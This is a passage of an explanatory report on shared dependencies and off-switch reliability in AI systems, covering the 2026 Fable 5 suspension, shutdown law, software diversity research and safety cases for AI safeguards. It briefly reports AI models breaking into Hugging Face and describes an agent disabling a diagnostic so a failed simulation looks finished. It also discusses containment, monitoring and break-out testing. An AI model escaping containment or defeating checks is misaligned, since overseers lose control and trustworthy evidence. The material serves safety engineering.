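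Accounts differ on what happened in the hours before the order. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier notice of a security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic didn't explain why it couldn't separate foreign nationals from other users, but an AI company may know a customer's email address and payment details without knowing their nationality.

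The times in the table below come from Anthropic's statement, a log kept by the software blogger Willison (2026), and copies of status notices in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) and Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026). IsDown gives no time zone, so the table assumes its times are in UTC, which fits the times from the other sources.

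| Eastern time, 12–13 June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 on Claude's website and in Claude Code |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's developer interface starts to refuse Willison's requests |
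| 11:04 p.m. | Notion, which makes a workplace app, announces that it has disabled Fable 5 |
| 4:25 a.m. | Netlify, a web-hosting company, reports that Fable 5 requests through its AI gateway are failing |

The stop reached Willison 4 hours and 38 minutes after the government's letter. If the 90-minute deadline ran from that letter, Anthropic missed it by about three hours, but the source may have meant an earlier demand. The technical part was probably quick. Willison's script sent a request about once a minute, and it got a normal answer at 9:57 and a refusal at 9:59. Anthropic has not published what it did in the hours before that. It may have been getting legal advice, warning customers or preparing the change.

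Requests for Fable 5 returned an error message that the model was unavailable, with a recommendation to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. This shows that Anthropic's interface had stopped accepting requests for the model, but not whether Anthropic had also shut down the machines running it. Whether the machines were still running didn't matter for an order about customers' access, but an operator stopping an agent already at work would have to check them as well.

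### Copies sold through other companies

Anthropic could turn off its own interface, but it had to ask AWS to revoke access on AWS's platform. The last steps of the shutdown therefore depended on another company's staff and systems. The AWS notice covered every region.

The evidence for the other channels varies. GitHub (2026) reported suspending Fable 5 in all versions of its coding assistant, Copilot, on 12 June. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June but no suspension before the end of the month. A later Google Cloud forum post said the model would "be returning soon", so it must have been unavailable there at some point. For Microsoft's Foundry service, the source is a small news site, The State of AI. Its *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) includes Foundry among the services that lost the model "at once",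 although the notices above appeared over more than seven hours.

Companies that offered the model through their own services handled the suspension in two ways. Notion turned the model off in its product and moved its customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8. Netlify's gateway passed on requests, which then failed. If Anthropic's own switch had failed, Notion's would still have stopped Notion's customers from using the model, so a seller with its own switch adds some redundancy. That switch helps only if the seller hears about the order and decides to act on it.

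For customers, the suspension worked like a common-cause failure. A business outside the United States might have bought Fable 5 from AWS and kept Google Cloud as a backup, with different regions and login systems, but the same order applied to both copies. The British politician Al Carns said that hospitals had been using the model before it was switched off. Customers kept access to Anthropic's other models and could use Opus 4.8 as a replacement, but a wider order to the company could have removed that too.

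Access to Fable 5 returned after almost three weeks, according to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026), a Russian news report. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, while the model was still unavailable elsewhere. Notion closed its incident on 1 July.

The suspension was not a hard test of a shutdown mechanism and provides no evidence about c. The login systems, networks and control planes were working, the partners cooperated, and nothing about the government's concern made Anthropic's controls more likely to fail. Internal work can be quicker to stop because fewer companies have to act, as when Anthropic halted all its hacking tests in one day in July.

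### What the law requires

The order against Fable 5 relied on export controls, which govern who may receive a technology but don't require a company to build a working off switch. According to Nolan, this was the first time the American government had used such controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to stop some AI systems. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Once the rules for these systems take effect, their makers will have to design them so that a person can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, which must make them "come to a halt in a safe state". The phrase "safe state" matters because a sudden stop can itself do harm. But the article doesn't mention the login, network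 and control plane between the person and the system, so a stop button on a web page that fails whenever the system's own network fails could arguably satisfy it.

Article 15 of the same Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to faults. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this but doesn't require them. General-purpose models such as Claude come under a different part of the Act, where Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This resembles what the American government did in June 2026. Article 93 doesn't specify how the company must be able to carry out such a request.

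A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of the copies they controlled. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Even if it had become law, developers and cloud providers might have disagreed about who controlled a copy sold through another company's service.

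Companies' voluntary promises are mostly about when to stop. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. An operator can formally keep that promise without testing whether its stop command works during an outage.

None of these texts requires a control path that is independent of the system it stops. American nuclear rules do, in General Design Criterion 26, which calls for "two independent reactivity control systems of different design principles". One system uses control rods to control the nuclear reaction, and in many reactors the other adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water. Operators can still add boron if a fault jams the rods.

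## Ways to reduce shared dependence, and their limits

Building everything twice on different principles, as the nuclear rule requires for reactor control, is expensive. Software operators usually start with the cheaper measure of limiting how many machines a new fault can reach before anyone notices it.

### Stages, waiting times and rollback

Operators of a staged rollout choose the size of each stage, the wait between stages, and the measurements they use to decide whether to continue. A first stage of 1 per cent would have limited CrowdStrike's crash to about 85,000 machines, because the symptoms appeared at once. A slower fault can reach later stages before anyone notices it. The table shows how many machines have the faulty update when the first symptoms appear, assuming a fleet of 8.5 million machines and stages of 1, 10 and 100 per cent.

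| Time until the first symptoms | One hour between stages | One day between stages |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 90 minutes | 850,000 | 85,000 |
| 3 hours | 8.5 million | 85,000 |
| 30 hours | 8.5 million | 850,000 |

The slower schedule takes two days to reach everyone, which may be too long for a security update.

Which machines get an update first matters as well as how many. If a fault affects only an unusual set-up found on 100 machines in the fleet, a random 1 per cent of the fleet has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰). An operator can avoid this by including a few machines of every kind in the first stage.

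Operators can contain a faulty software update by installing it in one availability zone at a time, because the other zones still run the old version and can take over. If they instead update a tenth of the machines in every zone, every zone will have machines running the new version.

Automatic rollback compares the updated machines with the rest and restores the old version if they do worse. This requires a measurement that the fault affects, machines healthy enough to receive the old version, and a saved copy that works. These conditions failed, respectively, when Anthropic's models gave degraded answers, CrowdStrike's update crashed machines and Azure's backup was overwritten. Rolling back every machine at once is also an unstaged update. It is usually safer than installing a new version because the machines have run the old one before, but the old version may not be able to read data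 that the new version has written.

### Conditions that no stage tests

A rollout stage in which nothing breaks is evidence that an update is safe, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the mathematics of redundant software, gives the standard result. To be 99 per cent confident that a program fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, we need to see it handle about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a run that long would happen only 1 per cent of the time. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, we need about 46,000 demands.

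By this reckoning, if each machine in a first stage of 85,000 handles one event and none crashes, we can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, no more than about 460 of the 8.5 million machines would crash.

The calculation assumes that events in the test are independent and typical of later ones. But 85,000 machines running during the same hour share the same date, daily traffic pattern and often central settings, so they amount to a single test for a fault that depends on one of these. Suppose the trigger is a combination of heavy traffic and missing capacity that occurs at random on 1 day in 100. A one-day stage has a 1 per cent chance of meeting it, whether the stage contains 85 machines or 85,000. A two-week stage has a 13 per cent chance, and a 99 per cent chance would take 459 days. Microsoft's gateway defect got through its rollout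 in this way and stayed dormant until November.

Engineers can deliberately create conditions that could trigger latent faults, such as by replaying the busiest hour's traffic, setting the clock forward, removing some of the machines, or feeding the program a file with blank fields. Each of these tests might have revealed a latent fault involved in one of the outages of 2025 and 2026, but engineers have to think of the condition first.

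### Does separately written software fail separately?

Releasing an update in stages slows the spread of a fault, but every machine still ends up with the same program. Diversity means giving redundant parts different designs so that a single defect does not affect them all.

Running copies of the same software loosely in step gives some protection against shared failures at little extra cost. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies this way on two machines. According to a study cited by Littlewood and colleagues, this tolerated 82 per cent of the failures caused by software. Many software faults appear only when a machine is in a particular state, and the two machines were seldom in the same state. The method does little against a fault that any copy will hit as soon as it reads a bad file.

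N-version programming is the strong form of software diversity. Researchers first proposed it in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Several teams separately write programs from the same specification. The programs all receive the same input and a voter takes the majority answer, so a system of three gives the right result if any two programs do. Airbus used software diversity in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft.

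The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately and received the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases, then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

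The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when we would expect about 127 if they failed independently. The difference is larger for bigger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, when we would expect fewer than one, and eight programs failed at once on two cases.

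Having programmers work far apart did not make their programs fail independently. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together on about 2 cases, but they failed together on 325.

Some of the programmers had misunderstood the same piece of mathematics. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others had made.

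### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students, who had developed N-version programming, objected to the experiment. They argued that it used student programmers, a casual development process and too few acceptance tests. In their own experiment with six versions, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

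In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of cases, lower than any failure rate the critics had published. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input and identical faults may rarely do so. In the 1986 experiment, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. Each failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but this fault made two or more of them fail on the same case only 8 times.

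The best evidence in the dispute comes from a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part, and the development method was close to the one the critics recommended. These programs did not fail independently either, so Knight and Leveson have the better case on the narrow question of independence. According to the reply, nobody had tested in a controlled comparison whether a stricter process would reduce joint failures. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the correlation of faults debatable. Lyu was one of the original critics.

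The experiment is also weak evidence about large systems, because the longest program had only 1,004 lines and all of them solved one problem.

Knight and Leveson's results are often cited as a reason to reject diversity, which is a stronger conclusion than they drew. On average, a group of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 0.004 per cent of cases in their data, compared with 0.07 per cent for a single program. That is an improvement of about 17 times, although independent failures would have given one of several hundred times. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

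### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained the result in 1985 with a model that Littlewood and colleagues set out in detail. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a newly written program fails on it. Two teams that work in complete isolation each fail on that input with probability θ, so both fail with probability θ². When we average over all inputs, we get:

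P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is positive whenever difficulty varies, so even programs written by perfectly isolated teams will fail together more often than that.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five kinds of input.

| Kind of input | Share of all inputs | Difficulty |
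|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 per cent | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 3 | 0.4 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 4 | 0.45 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 5 | 0.05 per cent | 30 per cent |

A single program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034 per cent of inputs, but in the model they both fail on 0.37 per cent, about 110 times as many. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second also fails 64 per cent of the time.

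Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that must work differently, for example with different programming languages or test methods. Each method then has its own difficulty, θA or θB:

P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input. Programs written with method A fail on 2 per cent of the first kind and never on the second, and programs written with method B do the reverse, so each program fails on 1 per cent of inputs overall. Two A programs fail together on 0.02 per cent of inputs, twice the rate if their failures were independent, but an A program and a B program never fail together.

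This example is idealised, and it is hard to know in advance which methods complement each other. Littlewood and colleagues think it is impossible at present to justify assuming negative covariance for a real project. The quality of the second method also matters. If B programs failed on 10 per cent of every kind of input, an A and a B would fail together on 0.1 per cent, five times as often as two A programs.

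The models are relevant again because AI systems can write code cheaply. Shape of Code reports that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. If the same AI model writes all of them, the first model probably fits better than the second, since every version comes from a source with the same weaknesses. Safeguards around an AI model follow a similar pattern. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that much of the agreement among the safeguards they studied came from some harmful behaviours being easier to obtain than others.

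### Several clouds, chips or model providers

An organisation that buys the same service from two suppliers gets diversity only in the layers where the suppliers differ. Using two clouds protects against a fault in one cloud's login system, but not against a defect in an inference engine installed on both. Using two brands of chip protects against a fault in one brand's compiler, as Anthropic's use of three kinds of chip did in 2025, but not against a fault in a router that serves both. Models from two AI developers have different weights and usually different serving stacks, but they may run in the same data centre or behind the same gateway. A buyer therefore has to decide which fault to guard against before choosing a second supplier.

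Each additional supplier raises costs. An organisation has to rewrite its prompts for a second model, repeat its safety tests, train staff on another set of controls and store its data with both suppliers. Some costs don't double. For example, the organisation writes its requirements only once, although Littlewood and colleagues note that they must be more precise, because ambiguities will lead the versions to differ.

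Spare capacity is often the largest cost, as it is with availability zones. An organisation that splits its work equally among k suppliers and wants to survive the loss of one must pay for k/(k − 1) times the capacity it normally uses, which is twice as much with two suppliers and 1.25 times as much with five.

Buying capacity only in an emergency avoids this cost but relies on other customers not doing the same. Suppose four AI companies have equal shares of the market and each runs at 80 per cent of capacity. If one fails and its customers spread evenly over the others, each survivor receives a third more work and needs 107 per cent of its capacity. Switching companies would then fail even if every customer had tested it successfully, because they would all switch at once. The companies would have to run below 75 per cent of capacity to absorb the loss. Alternatively, customers can reduce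 the work that has to move by deciding beforehand which uses can stop for a day.

### Finding hidden dependencies

Neither staging nor diversity helps against a shared component that nobody knows about. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*, propose checking for these components before a failure. Engineers had mostly looked for shared causes after an outage. The proposed system, INDaaS, collects information about what each redundant system depends on and uses it to audit how independent the systems are.

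An audit like this can also put a lower limit on the beta factor without waiting for joint failures. For example, two safeguards might each be out of action 0.1 per cent of the time, and an audit might find that both need the same login service, which is down 0.02 per cent of the time. At least a fifth of each safeguard's outages are then shared, so beta is at least 0.2 for outages. Both safeguards are down together at least 0.02 per cent of the time, which is 200 times what it would be if their outages were independent. The true beta may be higher, because the audit may have missed other shared dependencies.

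Audits are hardest across company boundaries. Zhai (2015) points out that a service that rents from several clouds cannot identify what those clouds have in common, because no cloud provider is willing to disclose this sensitive information. Customers of AI companies have the same difficulty when status pages don't name the data centre. Private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol, partly solves this by letting two companies learn how many dependencies they share without showing each other their lists. Both companies still have to agree to take part and compile honest lists.

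Audits also become outdated. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) argues that a check before deployment, such as INDaaS, cannot detect causes that later updates introduce. It proposes repeating the audit at each important change, such as a system update. If changes add a new hidden dependency about once a year, and each remains until the next check, at least one is present about 37 per cent of the time with yearly checks, 12 per cent with quarterly checks and 4 per cent with monthly ones.

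The other way to find dependencies that nobody has recorded is to turn a service off on purpose and see what stops working. Engineers can do this at a quiet hour, after warning their colleagues, and restore the service as soon as something important fails.

The test has to last longer than any saved data that could hide a dependence. Saved copies of a directory lasted for up to about 20 minutes in OpenAI's outage of December 2024, so a 10-minute test would have suggested that its models could run without the control plane. If logins expire after a day, the test has to last more than a day, or engineers must delete the saved logins first.

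A test run when traffic is low will also miss faults that appear only under heavy traffic. Engineers tend to practise failures they can safely undo, as Facebook did before it lost its whole backbone. Kerravala (2026) argues in *Six days, six outages* that companies should plan for the failure of an entire service, not just a server or data centre. The column lists outages with apparently unrelated causes at Microsoft, Workday, the American aviation regulator, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Apple in November 2026.

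### Supervision from outside

A government supervisor may be able to obtain information that a cloud company won't give its customers. Finance has gone furthest with this kind of supervision. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets resilience rules for financial firms' technology and allows European supervisors to designate technology suppliers as critical to finance and oversee them directly. Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. On 20 October 2026, a power fault in one of Google Cloud's London zones disrupted card payments and transfers across Europe at Revolut, a financial-technology company. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the outage drew attention to how many European financial institutions depend on a few cloud providers.

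Both regimes exist to protect the financial system. A cloud company whose failure would stop payments falls within their purpose, and an AI developer that rents machines from it could benefit from any improvements. The developer itself would come under direct oversight only if financial firms depended on it enough for a supervisor to designate it. Even then, the supervisor would mainly care whether banks could keep operating. A bank can keep operating when an AI model's safeguards fail but the model still answers, so the supervisor could easily overlook the failure that matters most for AI safety.

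### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments and that the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems is still at an early stage. A developer with three safeguards that each miss 1 in 100 harmful requests might want to claim that only 1 in a million gets past all three. To justify multiplying the miss rates, the safety case needs three kinds of evidence.

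1. **A list of shared dependencies.** It should cover servers, logins, networks, update channels and suppliers, and also training data and the people who configure the safeguards. The same contractor's mistake affected four AI developers in 2026, although their models and safeguards were different.
2. **A test with each shared item switched off.** The developer turns off the login service, for example, and records whether each safeguard fails open or closed and whether engineers can still stop the model.
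3. **An estimate of beta, with its uncertainty.** Outages and shared mistakes need separate estimates.

To measure shared mistakes, the developer can test the second safeguard on just the requests that the first one missed. If each safeguard misses 1 harmful request in 100, it takes about 30,000 harmful test requests to collect 300 that the first one missed. Suppose the second safeguard also misses 33 of these 300. Its estimated miss rate on such requests is then 11 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 8 to 15 per cent. In a cautious safety case, the developer would use 15 per cent and claim that the pair misses 15 harmful requests in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent.

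The estimate is only as good as the test requests. Attackers look for requests that get past the safeguards, so theirs will succeed more often than those in an average test set. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's strongest classifier did much worse against their second kind of attack than against the first.

A developer could avoid estimating beta by testing all the safeguards together. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that no more than 1 in a million harmful requests gets through, it would need to run about 4.6 million harmful test requests and have all of them blocked. Claims for reactor safety systems are far more modest. Littlewood and colleagues report that the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and that the regulator accepted 1 in 1,000.

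Updates require more testing. Littlewood and colleagues describe the conservative approach to a newly corrected program, which is to treat it as new and count only the tests it has passed since the correction. Under this approach, an AI developer that changes its model or classifier every few weeks would have to repeat its tests each time. It can automate most of them, which makes repetition much cheaper than for a reactor, but the evidence cannot build up over years as it does for equipment that stays the same.

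OpenAI has moved towards safety cases since its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 29 September it proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at a task. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three pillars: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover this stage of training but not the use of models inside or outside the company.

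Some of the proposals would provide part of the evidence for independence. OpenAI recommends attacking every service that a model could reach during training, including its copy of internet pages, to find weaknesses. That requires a list of those services, which is a good start on listing shared dependencies. OpenAI also recommends storing records of AI agents' actions where nobody can alter them afterwards, so that the records survive a failure of the other safeguards. An alert system would automatically pause an affected run before it led to harm. The safety case would still have to show that the pause works when the network or login system has failed.

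By November OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection intended to reduce dependence on any single safeguard, and how the company evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. During training it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it is less sure that the model will behave well. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the containment, which directly tests one layer.

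OpenAI contains the model by limiting its privileges, running it on a virtual machine (a simulated computer that isolates the model from the real one) and cutting the whole cluster off from the internet. These protections might all fail together if one team configured them from the same wrong assumption, as happened when Anthropic and its contractor believed that a test network had no connection to the outside. To conclude that the combined protections are sufficient, OpenAI needs to estimate how often such joint failures happen, even if it never multiplies any probabilities.

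### What separation costs

Anything operators add to keep systems apart can itself fail. Workday, which provides personnel and finance software, had an outage on 13 November 2026 that affected more than 10,000 companies. Kerravala attributes it to an unintended connection between the company's live databases and its disaster-recovery environment, which existed to limit outages. Similarly, AWS ran three DNS Enactors for redundancy, which made the race between them possible.

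Separation can also get in the way of other precautions. Boeing decided against writing separate versions of the software for its 777 aircraft because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers. That communication helps to catch errors in the requirements, which would affect every version. Boeing used different processors instead, which kept some diversity without dividing its engineers.

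Running safeguards on separate servers increases downtime if the safeguards fail closed. Suppose a service uses two classifiers, each down 0.1 per cent of the time, and refuses requests whenever either is unavailable. The service is down about 43 minutes a month if the classifiers share servers and fail together, and about 86 minutes if they run on separate servers and fail independently. No unchecked request gets through in either case, so separate servers don't make the service safer during an outage. They do if the classifiers fail open, because one can keep checking requests while the other is down.

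A third classifier could reduce the downtime. If the service needs answers from any two of the three, it is down for about 8 seconds a month when the outages are independent. If a tenth of the outages hit all three at once, it is down for more than 4 minutes a month, nearly all of it from the shared cause. Checking is also weaker whenever one of the three is missing.

Moving to stricter separation can also interrupt work. In August 2026 OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving its Astra models or models for hacking and cyber defence. A significant number of projects stayed paused until the company could move them to the new environments. It moved safety and alignment work first.

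The expense is easier to justify for some systems than for others. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. In the paper's example, an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation might make it finish by switching off the diagnostic that showed the problem, and then nobody would have the evidence to see what had gone wrong. An independent monitor needs its own record of the diagnostics to catch this. DeBardeleben would set the amount of checking by what the system can change and how hard the change is to undo. An assistant that only reads and summarises logs needs much less separation than an agent that can change the simulation and submit new jobs.
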